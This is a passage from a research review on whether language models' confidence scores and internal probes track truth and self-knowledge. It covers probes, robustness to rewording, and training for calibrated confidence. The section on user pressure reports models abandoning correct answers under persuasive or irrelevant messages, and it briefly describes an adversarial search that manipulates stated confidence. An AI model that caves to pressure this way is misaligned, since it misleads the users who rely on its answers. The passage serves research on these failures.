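The probe that reads only the question does at least as well as the token scores, which suggests that much of the signal is about the question. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) trained question-only probes on trivia in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probes also predicted success on other sets of knowledge questions better than the models' stated confidence did.

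Linear probes that predict whether a model will answer correctly may be detecting how hard a question is for any model. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe predicted whether a model's program would pass its tests before the model had written any of it, with an AUC of 0.881. Prompt length alone gave an AUC of 0.657. The probe therefore used more than length, but length is a crude measure of difficulty, so the probe may still have been detecting difficulty.

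*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) makes a stricter comparison, between correct and incorrect attempts at the same question, in models that pass their activations through the same layers several times. Early in the reasoning, before a model had committed to an answer, its activations helped to distinguish correct attempts from incorrect ones. Question difficulty can't explain this, since it is the same for both attempts. Across different questions, the activations added little to what difficulty and other easily computed signals already predicted.

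Probes are also poor at detecting errors that a model repeats. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained probes to identify different patterns in the answers. Across four models, the AUC was 0.84 to 0.90 for identifying questions that got more than ten different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for identifying those where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. The activations seem to indicate more clearly whether a model will vary its answers than whether it is consistently wrong.

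### Why probes and outputs disagree

A probe sometimes gives a low probability to an answer that the model's output ranks above the alternatives. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined such disagreements in two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, and found that most of them could be explained without assuming that the model represents the truth internally and outputs something else.

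One study compared each model's output probabilities with those of a linear probe on three sets of questions. GPT-J's probes were well calibrated on all three, but its outputs were reasonably calibrated only on science questions and poorly calibrated on the other two sets. Most disagreements occurred when the probe, the output or both were uncertain. Cases in which the probe was confidently right and the output confidently wrong were rare on two of the sets and more common on the third, CREAK, a collection of true and false claims. However, the probes also made many errors on CREAK.

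Better calibration can improve accuracy on yes-or-no questions. If a model leans towards "yes" when uncertain, removing this bias will change some of its answers. The probe learns such adjustments from labelled examples, but the model's ordinary output is not tuned on them. When the researchers trained GPT2-XL further on correct answers, it beat the probe by 6.9 percentage points on the science questions and 4.0 on CREAK, though the probe stayed 1.7 points ahead on the remaining set.

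The probes and the outputs also each contained some information that the other lacked. On the science questions, GPT-J's output was right 84.1% of the time and its probe 88.6%, but a weighted average of their probabilities was right 90.5% of the time. If the probe had only recalibrated the output, adding the output back would not have improved accuracy.

### One truth direction or many?

A probe that detected truth itself should work on any subject. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the other nine. Most beat chance, but they rarely beat the model's token scores, which need no training. The probes transferred best between tasks that require similar skills, such as recalling facts.

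Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, compared the directions of probes trained on different tasks. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Most pairs of tasks had a similarity below 0.5. The highest was above 0.7, for two sets of general-knowledge questions, and probes transferred well between them. Probes trained on biology or mathematics did not transfer well to other tasks.

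The word "orthogonal" in the title is too strong for some of these results. In the 3,584-dimensional space of the paper's main model, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.02 of zero, so 0.3 would be a substantial overlap. Marks and Tegmark point out that an ordinary linear probe can tilt away from the truth direction to avoid interference from other features. Two probes could therefore point in different directions even if the model represented truth the same way for both tasks.

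Poor transfer to new tasks is harder to explain away. A probe that Azizian and colleagues trained on six of their seven tasks did much worse on the seventh than a probe trained on that task. A single probe trained on all seven did almost as well as the specialised ones, so one set of weights can cover several tasks if the probe is trained on examples of each.

A more general truth direction may exist for simple facts. Poulis and colleagues found that, in the later layers of Llama 3.1 8B, probes for facts about cities pointed in increasingly similar directions from one layer to the next. Asking the model to judge whether a statement was correct could also improve transfer between factual tasks. But probes transferred much worse when a statement required several steps, such as counting cities or checking that (37 + 15) − 4 = 48. More varied training may help, since earlier work they review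 found better transfer after training on over 40 datasets. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reports that changes in wording are a further difficulty.

### When an internal state counts as a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein set four standards for belief-like states a year after their critique, and the evidence that models meet them is mixed. The best probes for simple facts are accurate, and in the middle layers they are coherent enough to handle negation. The evidence for uniformity across subjects is much weaker. But Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity as a practical requirement, which a model could meet without having a single truth direction. Researchers could still find out what a model represents as true about a new subject if they had a reliable rule for where to look, such as later layers for more complicated statements.

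A probe can produce accurate probabilities that play no part in the model's own processing. In their earlier critique, Levinstein and Herrmann compare the probe to someone who forecasts share prices by reversing everything an always-wrong uncle says. The forecasts are excellent, but the uncle doesn't believe them or invest according to them. Similarly, a probe learns to turn activations into the labels that people supplied, whether or not the model itself uses the activations that way.

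Marks and Tegmark's interventions are evidence that the model uses what the probes detect, but only in a task where it has to write TRUE or FALSE. A belief should also affect what a model does in other tasks, such as giving advice or solving a problem. Herrmann and Levinstein explain why this is hard to test. If someone changes a noun in the activations from singular to plural, the model should write "are" instead of "is". The right response to a changed belief is less obvious because it depends on what the model is trying to do, and true beliefs are as useful for deceiving people as for informing them.

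More recently, researchers have trained probes to predict the results of interventions. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), researchers let a model reason through a question, then copied one activation from that reasoning into a second run, in which the model had to answer immediately. On average, copying recovered the correct answer for 17% of the activations in Llama 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B. The researchers then trained linear probes to predict from an activation whether copying it would recover the correct answer. They still needed an answer key to label the activations, but their labels recorded how copying an activation affected the model's answer, whereas an ordinary probe's labels record only whether a statement or answer is correct.

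## Why does calibration fail on new questions and altered wording?

Anyone who recalibrates a score or fits a probe learns the frequencies from one collection of questions, and the next collection may be different. Suppose a model gives every answer in some collection a score of 0.80. On ordinary questions it is right 95% of the time. On trap questions, where the obvious answer is wrong, it is right 20% of the time. If 80% of the questions are ordinary, its accuracy is

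0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.80,

and the score is perfectly calibrated. If only 20% are ordinary, its accuracy is

0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.35,

and the same score is 45 points too high. The model hasn't become worse at either kind of question. Only the mix has changed, which is the simplest case of what researchers call distribution shift. If s is the share of ordinary questions, accuracy is 0.20 + 0.75s, so a score of 0.80 is correct for exactly one mix. The Brier score rises from 0.16 to 0.43, which is worse than the 0.25 that a forecaster would get by always saying 50%.

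Whether a system is calibrated therefore depends on the questions it is asked. Relabelling 0.80 as 0.35 would correct its scores on the new mix of questions, but they would be wrong again if the old mix returned. A system that gave ordinary questions 0.95 and traps 0.20 would be calibrated on any mix of the two, but it would have to tell them apart.

People who build hard tests deliberately change the mix of questions. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 expert-level questions, with contributions from nearly 1,000 specialists. According to the University of Sydney (2026), its organisers tried every question on leading AI models and rejected any that a model answered correctly. Most of the models first tested on the exam had a root-mean-square calibration error above 70%.

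This kind of filtering can produce a large calibration error by itself. A model that is 90% confident on each of 1,000 questions and right on 900 of them is perfectly calibrated on that set. If a test keeps only the 100 questions the model got wrong, its confidence is still 90% but its accuracy is zero. The models were overconfident on Humanity's Last Exam, but that is poor evidence about their calibration on ordinary questions.

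A change of subject can have the same effect without any filtering. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), which included Anthropic's Sonnet 5, warns that good calibration may not carry over to specialised fields. It used only 99 short questions per model, too few to measure how much calibration is lost.

### Unfamiliar wording

Rewording can also make a model less accurate on questions it used to get right, so even a score calibrated separately on ordinary questions and traps would be wrong. This also affects methods with a mathematical guarantee, such as conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible answers that is guaranteed to contain the right one at least, say, 90% of the time. The guarantee assumes that the questions used to set up the method and the questions it meets later are interchangeable. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware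 Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) explains that the guarantee holds if a language model rewords all the questions in the same way, or none of them. It needs extra conditions if only the later questions are reworded, as happens when users rephrase questions after the developers have finished their checks.

A probe can fail on reworded statements because the activations no longer separate true statements from false ones, or because they separate them in a direction that the old probe doesn't use. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues tested for the loss of separation by fitting new probes to each altered set of statements. Their results therefore can't be explained by a probe trained on one task failing on another.

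They used Azaria and Mitchell's simple statements, plus questions paired with right and wrong answers from MMLU, TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA, a set of questions that require some reasoning. They altered the statements by adding one to five typos, inserting stray punctuation, negating them, reordering the words in the style of the Star Wars character Yoda ("Much to learn, you still have"), or machine-translating them into French and Spanish. They tested ten models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters and fitted over 2,000 probes, some linear and some small neural networks like Azaria and Mitchell's. They also measured P(True), giving the model six worked examples.

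Haller and colleagues put the alterations on one scale using perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average log loss per token. A model that gives every token of a sentence a probability of 10% has a perplexity of 10 on that sentence, and unfamiliar wording has a higher perplexity. The team could check this for one model, OLMo, because its training text is public. Statements with rarer word sequences in that text tended to have higher perplexity, with a correlation of −0.69 between perplexity and a measure of how common the sequences were.

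All three methods had an AUC of at least 0.96 for Llama 3.1 8B on the simple statements in their original wording. The AUC fell as the average perplexity of the altered statements rose. The table gives the slope of a straight line fitted to this relationship. A slope of zero means no decline, and a more negative slope means a faster decline.

| Model | Neural-network probe, simple statements | P(True), simple statements | Neural-network probe, MMLU | P(True), MMLU |
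|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.45 | −0.71 | −1.30 | −1.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −0.64 | −1.76 | −1.95 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −0.37 | −5.30 | −0.92 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.68 | −0.70 | −1.66 | −1.46 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −0.62 | −0.70 | −1.20 | −1.08 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.07 | −0.08 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.17 | −0.19 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

The models differ widely. The Gemma models barely declined on the simple statements and showed no clear decline on MMLU. Llama 3.1 70B had by far the steepest decline when measured with a probe, but a fairly gentle one when measured with P(True). Some of these differences may come from the scale, because each model's slope depends on its own perplexities. If typos raise perplexity less in a large model than in a small one, the same loss of AUC gives the large model a steeper line. A flat line can also be misleading when the AUC starts low.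 Haller and colleagues left Llama 3.2 1B out of their comparison of model sizes because its AUC on the simple statements started at only 0.59, which left little room for decline.

The signal weakened even on questions the model answered correctly. When Haller and colleagues kept only those MMLU questions for Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC was higher but fell about as fast as on the full set. Accuracy on a topic also did not predict how well the signal would hold up. The model got 86% of the questions right in both sociology and high-school world history, but the slope was −0.57 in sociology and −2.04 in world history. The history questions were about ten times as long, which may be part of the reason. The signal was no more robust on topics with more familiar wording.

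### Negation and translation

Negation barely changed the AUC of either kind of probe, but it lowered the AUC of P(True). Haller and colleagues conclude that the activations still separate true statements from false ones under negation, and that the failures Levinstein and Herrmann reported earlier came from the trained probes.

But the probes may have succeeded just by detecting how closely the words are associated and reversing the sign. A new probe can do well this way when every statement in the set contains "not", without using anything that combines the association with the "not". This shortcut is harder to use with P(True), because nobody refits the model, which may be why P(True) got worse. The middle-layer probes of Poulis and colleagues are better evidence that a model takes "not" into account, because they ranked negated statements correctly after training only on plain ones.

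Translation did not noticeably raise perplexity, but it lowered AUC more than expected from the other changes. The French and Spanish sentences were apparently ordinary text to the model, so unfamiliar wording is a poor explanation for the drop. The model may separate true from false less clearly in French than in English, or machine translation errors may have changed whether some statements were true.

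Some of the other alterations are unnatural, as Haller and colleagues acknowledge. At its most intense, the punctuation test put a stray symbol after every fifth character, which few users would do. Random typos can also remove information, since a changed letter in a name may leave even a human reader unsure who is meant. More natural paraphrases would be a better test, but it is hard to automatically generate paraphrases that keep the meaning and use unfamiliar enough wording.

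The experiment measured discrimination rather than calibration. A probe fitted to misspelt statements would still be roughly calibrated on similar ones, even if its AUC were low. But in practice, a probe fitted to clean text has to handle typos without being refitted. It will be overconfident on misspelt text if the misspellings make true and false statements harder to separate but leave its scores as extreme as before.

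### Paraphrases

Ordinary paraphrases seem to do less damage. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) tested 24 scenarios and found that when paraphrases kept the same information, the probabilities stayed within a preset margin in at least 93.8% of cases. Reordering the information was sometimes harmful.

Stated confidence can also stay fairly consistent when the request for it changes. *Look It Up* (2025) asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet to rate their confidence on the same 100 questions, using two versions of the request. The two sets of ratings had correlations of 0.84 to 0.88, which leaves roughly a quarter of the variation in one set unexplained by the other.

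*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that most of the models tested changed some of their answers when benchmark questions were paraphrased, and even the most consistent models did so occasionally. Several of the most consistent models were also among the less accurate, so consistency alone isn't a sign of knowledge.

A confidence score can stay steady under rewording because it doesn't depend on the answer's meaning. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested ten methods of estimating confidence on 11 models, including GPT-4o, with four sets of factual questions. The methods included token probabilities, P(True), stated confidence and probes. A good score should stay the same when someone rewords the instructions or the model rewords its answer, but change when the answer's meaning changes. Most methods were steady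 under rewording, but they often gave similar scores to answers with different meanings.

Xia and colleagues show with a simulation that the usual measures can miss this problem. They generate 100,000 questions with ten answers each. Every question has a difficulty d, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and each answer has a probability of 1 − d of being right. A score that is always 1 − d has a calibration error of about 0.01, a Brier score of 0.17 and an AUC of 0.83. These are good results, but the score gives all ten answers to a question the same confidence, so "Paris" and "Rome" would get the same number as answers to a question about the capital of France.

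This score would pass any paraphrasing test because it doesn't depend on the answer's words. Testing rewording alone is therefore risky, since a method can improve its result by relying less on the answer.

### User pressure and misleading context

Some changes to a conversation affect a model's confidence without changing the facts. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models a question and then replied with a message meant to persuade them to change their answer. The table gives the calibration error on TriviaQA, in percentage points, before and after the message. In the last row, a small neural network estimates confidence from the model's activations.

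| Confidence measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability of the answer | 6.4 → 26.4 | 24.1 → 33.4 | 10.2 → 15.5 |
| Stated confidence | 22.0 → 41.7 | 43.6 → 58.2 | 26.4 → 30.9 |
| P(True) | 22.9 → 32.5 | 31.4 → 38.3 | 25.7 → 27.4 |
| Trained network | 5.0 → 2.3 | 7.7 → 3.1 | 8.3 → 9.2 |

The calibration error of the average token probability of Llama's answers also rose on two other sets of questions, by about 14 and 10 points. The model changed right answers to wrong ones far more often than the reverse. In 23.7% of the conversations where its confidence rose after the message, it had changed a right answer to a wrong one.

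The model's accuracy fell much more than its confidence when bad arguments changed its answers. Changing an answer after an objection can be reasonable, since people often object because an answer is wrong. But if the model had been using the objection as evidence of a mistake, its confidence should have fallen further.

The trained network kept the calibration error below 10% on all three sets of questions. It trained on marked answers from before and after persuasion, so it could learn how often the model is right when someone has just pressed it to change its mind. This works if the developers have collected examples of the pressure that users will apply, but it isn't guaranteed to work for other kinds of pressure.

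Models differ in how much a user's opinion affects them. *AssertBench* (2025) compared the calibration of several models when users framed claims in three ways. Calibration error was lowest with positive framing and highest with negative framing. The gap between the best and worst conditions was nearly 68 percentage points for OpenAI's o3-mini but only 15 for the Anthropic models, and some models' accuracy shifted by more than 30%. Both companies have since replaced these models, but the size of the difference suggests that sensitivity to a user's opinion depends a lot on training.

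Even remarks with no bearing on the question can change a model's stated confidence. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers began the prompt with a short comment that was critical, approving or irrelevant. These comments consistently raised the models' stated confidence and weakened its correlation with their token probabilities. Criticism and approval can't both be good reasons for more confidence. Telling the models to match their stated confidence to those probabilities made no significant difference.

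Surrounding text can also affect a model's confidence in its own reasoning. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) asked a model how confident it was in partial solutions it had written. On average, the model was more confident in the same solution when the prompt contained additional context than when the problem stood alone.

False information in the prompt has a stronger effect because it can also change the answer. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025) tested models on questions they mostly answered correctly without added context. With misleading context, they mostly answered incorrectly, and some models, including Qwen2.5 7B, became more confident. Accurate context made models both more confident and more often right. The models apparently used accurate and misleading context in the same way, so their confidence was only as reliable as the context.

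An attacker can also look for harmful changes on purpose. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes a program that searched for changes to the prompt that would lower the model's stated confidence. Most of the defences tested either didn't help or made things worse. Such an attacker resembles Nature in the forecasting game, but a deployed model usually lacks the feedback that protects the forecaster's calibration.

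### Answering correctly every time

Most of these experiments used small or older models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 newer ones on tasks most people find easy, such as counting objects in a picture or following simple rules. The exam measures accuracy rather than confidence, but it shows how far success on one version of a question carries over to another.

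The exam's 544 prompts form 136 families of four. Each family has an original question and three variants with different wording, objects or layout but the same logic. A model passes a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly in each of four attempts. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but passed an average of only 85.8% of the families.

Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, getting 97.8% of single answers right and passing 92.4% of families. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed 80.5% of families, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7%, and the weakest model passed 18.6%.

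Some of this drop is expected because it is harder to be right 16 times than once. If each of Astra's answers had an independent 97.8% chance of being right, it would pass about 70% of families (0.978 to the power of 16). It did much better because its errors were concentrated in a few families. When a set of 16 answers contained any errors, about 29% of the answers were wrong on average.

The difficult families are like the trap questions in the opening example. A model with Astra's 97.8% accuracy on the whole exam would be perfectly calibrated there if it gave every answer 97.8% confidence, but it would be badly overconfident on these families. Someone who built a new test entirely from them would conclude that the model was poorly calibrated.

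The exam includes an original question only if at least one of five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, got it wrong at least once in four attempts. It was also meant to contain questions on which a failure would look absurd. The results therefore don't show how often leading models fail on everyday questions in general.

Wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam are also weak evidence about whether models understand language, because a model can understand "How many mugs are steaming?" and still miscount the mugs. Visual perception problems accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that models misjudged a position, direction or path in 31% of the wrong answers and miscounted objects in another 23%.

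### Are people's judgements any steadier?

One could argue that a system doesn't understand a statement if it changes its verdict when only the spelling, the word order or the user's tone has changed. On this argument, the system was responding to something other than what the statement says.

People would fail this test too. They tend to rate a statement as more likely to be true if they have come across it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. They also tend to more readily believe statements that are easy to read. Repetition and ease of reading resemble the familiar wording that helped the models in Haller and colleagues' experiment. We don't conclude from this that people can't understand sentences, so sensitivity to familiarity must be compatible with some understanding.

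People's judgements also vary when the wording stays the same. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) reviews research on marking, including a study by Messer and colleagues in which 28 graders of computing work used the same marking scheme. Their marks showed almost no agreement, and individual graders were inconsistent when they marked the same work again. In a British clinical examination for doctors, differences in examiners' strictness alone changed about one pass-or-fail result in 25. Marking differs from judging whether a statement is true, but the graders and examiners presumably understood what they were assessing.

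People also fall for trick questions. On SimpleBench, a test of everyday reasoning with many of them, nine people without specialist knowledge averaged 83.7%, while Claude Fable scored 81.9%. The test's website has since crossed out its claim that people outperform every model. People who get a trick question wrong have usually understood the words but missed the trick, and they may be very confident in their answer. Overconfidence on a new mix of questions is therefore poor evidence that a system doesn't understand them.

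However, the comparison with people doesn't show that models understand anything. Forecaster B, who couldn't read the statements and judged them by their filing cabinet, was also fragile. Fragility can come from a bias that distorts understanding or from a surface clue that replaces it. To tell these apart, researchers have to test statements where the clue and the content suggest different answers, and see how much of the ability remains. B would have none left, whereas someone who understands a false claim but has heard it many times may rate it somewhat too high but can usually still tell it from its negation.

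By this standard, the evidence about models is mixed. Poulis and colleagues' middle-layer probes still ranked statements correctly when word association suggested the wrong ranking, which B's method could never do. But the models that became more confident after both criticism and approval were responding to something unrelated to the question. A direct comparison would need people and models to judge the same statements with the same alterations. Humanity's First Exam comes closest, since it kept an original question only if at least three of four people answered it correctly. Faisal reports that these people were right 90.8% of the time on a single attempt, less often than the best models. But nobody tested whether they could get all 16 answers in a family right. If their errors were independent, they would do so only about 21% of the time.

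## Does an accurate confidence score show that a model knows its own limits?

A confidence score can predict a model's mistakes without containing information specific to that model. It may track how hard a question is for anyone, how concentrated the model's answers are, or whether this particular model will be right. These are usually correlated, but made-up examples show how they can differ.

| Question | Other models | This model's ten answers | This model's usual answer |
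|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of France? | Nearly all right | All the same | Right |
| Who was mayor of a certain small town in 1952? (Its training text included the town's history.) | Nearly all wrong | All the same | Right |
| When was a certain minor poet born? | Nearly all wrong | All different | Wrong |
| How much of their brains do people use? (It has learned the myth.) | Mostly right | All the same | Wrong |

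A score based on difficulty would be too low for the mayor question and too high for the brain myth question. A score based on concentration would be accurate for the mayor question but still too high for the myth question. Only a score that tracked this model's own success would be accurate for all four questions.

### Predicting success before answering

Kadavath and colleagues trained models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, before giving one. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, the training data included 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". They added a small component that turned the model's activations at the end of the question into a probability, and trained both it and the model to lower the log loss.

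The largest model's P(IK) was well calibrated on new trivia questions. The table compares a version trained only on trivia with one also trained on arithmetic, story completion and programming. Neither was trained on GSM8K.

| Task | AUC, trivia only | AUC, four tasks | Brier score, trivia only | Brier score, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
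| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Programming | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

Calibration on new tasks was often poor even where discrimination was good. After training only on trivia, P(IK) separated the arithmetic questions the model could answer from those it couldn't with an AUC of 0.93, but its Brier score was more than four times as high as after training on arithmetic. On story completion, P(IK) was low for nearly every item.

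P(IK) also changed with information in the prompt. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the largest model had a P(IK) of 18%. P(IK) rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question. The increase was sensible, but it isn't evidence of self-knowledge, because the article would make the question easier for anyone.

A better test compared two models of the same design and similar ability that were trained on different text. Model A alone answered 650 of the trivia questions correctly, and model B alone answered another 826. A's P(IK) averaged 46% on the questions only A got right and 41% on those only B got right. B's averaged 48% on its own questions and 41% on A's. If P(IK) had measured only general difficulty, both models would have given higher scores to the same group of questions. Instead, each gave higher scores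 to the questions it could answer itself, but only by about 6 points.

Kadavath and colleagues also trained each of two models, A and B, to predict the other's results. B predicted its own success with an AUC of 0.872, while A, trained on the same record of B's answers, predicted B's success with an AUC of 0.846. Both models predicted A's success with an AUC of 0.863. An outsider with access to a model's past results could therefore predict its success as well as the model itself, or almost as well.

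### Training models to state their confidence

P(IK) comes from an added component, but models can also learn to write their confidence in words or numbers. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), Lin, Hilton and Evans trained GPT-3 to add a confidence level such as "90%" or "high" to its answers to arithmetic questions. They chose arithmetic because the questions that are hard for GPT-3 differ from those that are hard for people. GPT-3 did better than most people on a computer security quiz but much worse on questions like 2 × 3 × 7, so it couldn't become calibrated by copying how confident people sound.

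GPT-3's stated confidence stayed moderately calibrated when the types of arithmetic question changed. Neither its token probabilities nor simple clues such as the size of the numbers could fully explain this. GPT-3 might still have learned from its marked answers which kinds of question it tended to get wrong, just as a teacher could learn this by marking its work. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person whose beliefs it doesn't share, though they think this is unlikely for a model that is calibrated on diverse questions.

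Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, built calibration into reinforcement learning, which usually makes models overconfident because it rewards only correct answers. Their model writes an answer and a confidence q, and receives

reward = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states p, its average reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². It therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating that answer's true probability.

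Without the first c, the model could get a perfect score by giving answers certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Log loss would leave this loophole open even with the first c, because an answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberate mistake with 0% confidence would earn zero.

The researchers trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from different paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model couldn't always find the answer. They then tested it on new HotpotQA questions and on six other datasets, which covered trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

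| Source of the confidence | AUC, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | AUC, other datasets | Calibration error, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's stated confidence | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Stated confidence after reward for correctness only | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Stated confidence after reward for correctness and calibration | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| Separate model trained to judge the answers | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
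| Linear probe | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.38 |

The results in the second row are about the same as those of a model that always says it is 100% sure. Such a model would have an AUC of 0.50 and, if it got 63% of the HotpotQA questions right as the tested model did, a calibration error of 0.37.

With the new reward, the model's confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones almost as well on the other datasets as on HotpotQA, but its calibration error was seven times as high on the others. Damani and colleagues note that calibration error is often still high outside the training domain and that the model can give high confidence to several contradictory answers.

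The model was somewhat better calibrated when it analyzed its uncertainty in writing before stating its confidence. Without this step, its calibration error was 0.09 on HotpotQA and 0.26 on other datasets. The same analysis reduced the HotpotQA error of the model trained with the ordinary reward only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the change in reward.

### What this training teaches

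Good results after training don't show what the model has learned to track. *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition When Trained to Predict Their Own Accuracy* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) studied this in ten small open-weight models, whose internal settings anyone can download. Metacognition means monitoring and regulating one's own thinking.

The models learned to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic before answering them. A model's accuracy on a question was the probability it gave to the correct option. The researchers kept whole topics, such as philosophy and ophthalmology, out of the training data and used them for testing.

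Before training, the researchers asked the models to write down an estimate of their own accuracy. On the held-out topics, the correlation between these estimates and actual accuracy averaged 0.04. After training, the researchers read the estimates from a linear probe instead, and the correlation was 0.73. Because the method also changed, the two figures don't show how much of the improvement is due to changes in the model. A probe fitted to the original model might already have done much better than the written estimates.

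Yax and colleagues then compared the trained estimates with output consistency, which they define as

1 − (entropy of the probabilities of the options)/(highest possible entropy).

Output consistency is 0 if the model divides its probability evenly among the options and 1 if it puts all of it on one option. With four options, a model that gives 97% to one and 1% to each of the others scores 0.88, whether or not that first option is correct.

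On medical questions, the estimates of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated more strongly with output consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The estimates were far too high on many questions where the model reliably chose a wrong option. They also never fell below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing among four options, although the model's real accuracy was often lower. On arithmetic, the estimates correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with output consistency (0.84).

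This difference probably arose because some test questions were closer to the training questions than others. The held-out arithmetic topic was easy multiplication, and the training data included easy addition and harder multiplication. Philosophy and ophthalmology were much further from the training data. When models trained on arithmetic predicted their accuracy on science and medicine, their estimates followed output consistency instead. Across 38,581 test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the closer the estimate tended to be to output consistency rather than accuracy.

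Yax and colleagues compare the tracking of accuracy to third-person knowledge, because the model has learned its record on certain topics and an observer who had seen that record could have learned the same thing. Tracking consistency is more like first-person knowledge, because it uses the model's own state. It is also more than a copy of the output probabilities, since it persisted when the researchers placed the probe in the middle of the network, while accuracy tracking largely disappeared.

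The estimates that best predicted a model's success were therefore ones an outsider might also have been able to make. The first-person signal worked on new subjects but missed errors the model made consistently, a weakness it shares with semantic entropy.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about training. They ask a model a trivia question and, in a separate conversation, whether it knows the answer. They measure self-knowledge with a statistic called d′, which compares how often the model says "yes" for questions it gets right with how often it says "yes" for questions it gets wrong. A d′ of 0 means that a "yes" is no evidence that the model gets the question right, and a d′ of about 1 is moderate.

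| Model | Answers right | Says it knows | "Yes" or "no" matches the result | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85.2% | 92.6% | 84.7% | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.7% | 96.3% | 90.7% | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.2% | 82.2% | 81.9% | 0.95 |

All three models would have had more matches if they had said "yes" every time. Gemini's share would have risen from 90.7% to 92.7%. The share of matches is therefore a poor measure of self-knowledge, but d′ shows that the models had some information about which questions they would get right.

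Park and colleagues trained small models by randomly changing their parameters and moving towards the versions whose claims to know best matched whether they answered correctly. Correct answers also earned some reward. The d′ of one Qwen model rose from 0.29 to 1.02. The improvement carried over to other datasets and languages, and to invented facts that they had taught a model beforehand. General difficulty is a less plausible explanation for the result on invented facts, because other models have never seen them. But the improvement could come from better use of output consistency, which also transferred in Yax and colleagues' experiments.

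### Does a model know more about itself than about other models?

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks, then compared the replies with the models' actual results. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Moran and Whiting use "calibration" to mean discrimination. Their results don't show whether the models' probabilities match frequencies, since each reply was only "yes" or "no".

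The models mostly rated the same factual questions as hard. They differed mainly in how hard a question had to be before they answered "no". The pattern was strongest on questions from SQuAD, a reading test, with the passages removed. There, a single shared scale accounted for about 55% of the variation in the models' confidence.

This shared scale matched the questions' real difficulty only roughly. Its correlation with a similar scale based on the models' results was 0.59 over all the SQuAD questions, but 0.23 among questions on which the models differed substantially in both confidence and results. Much of the agreement between confidence and success came from questions that nearly every model got right or nearly every model got wrong.

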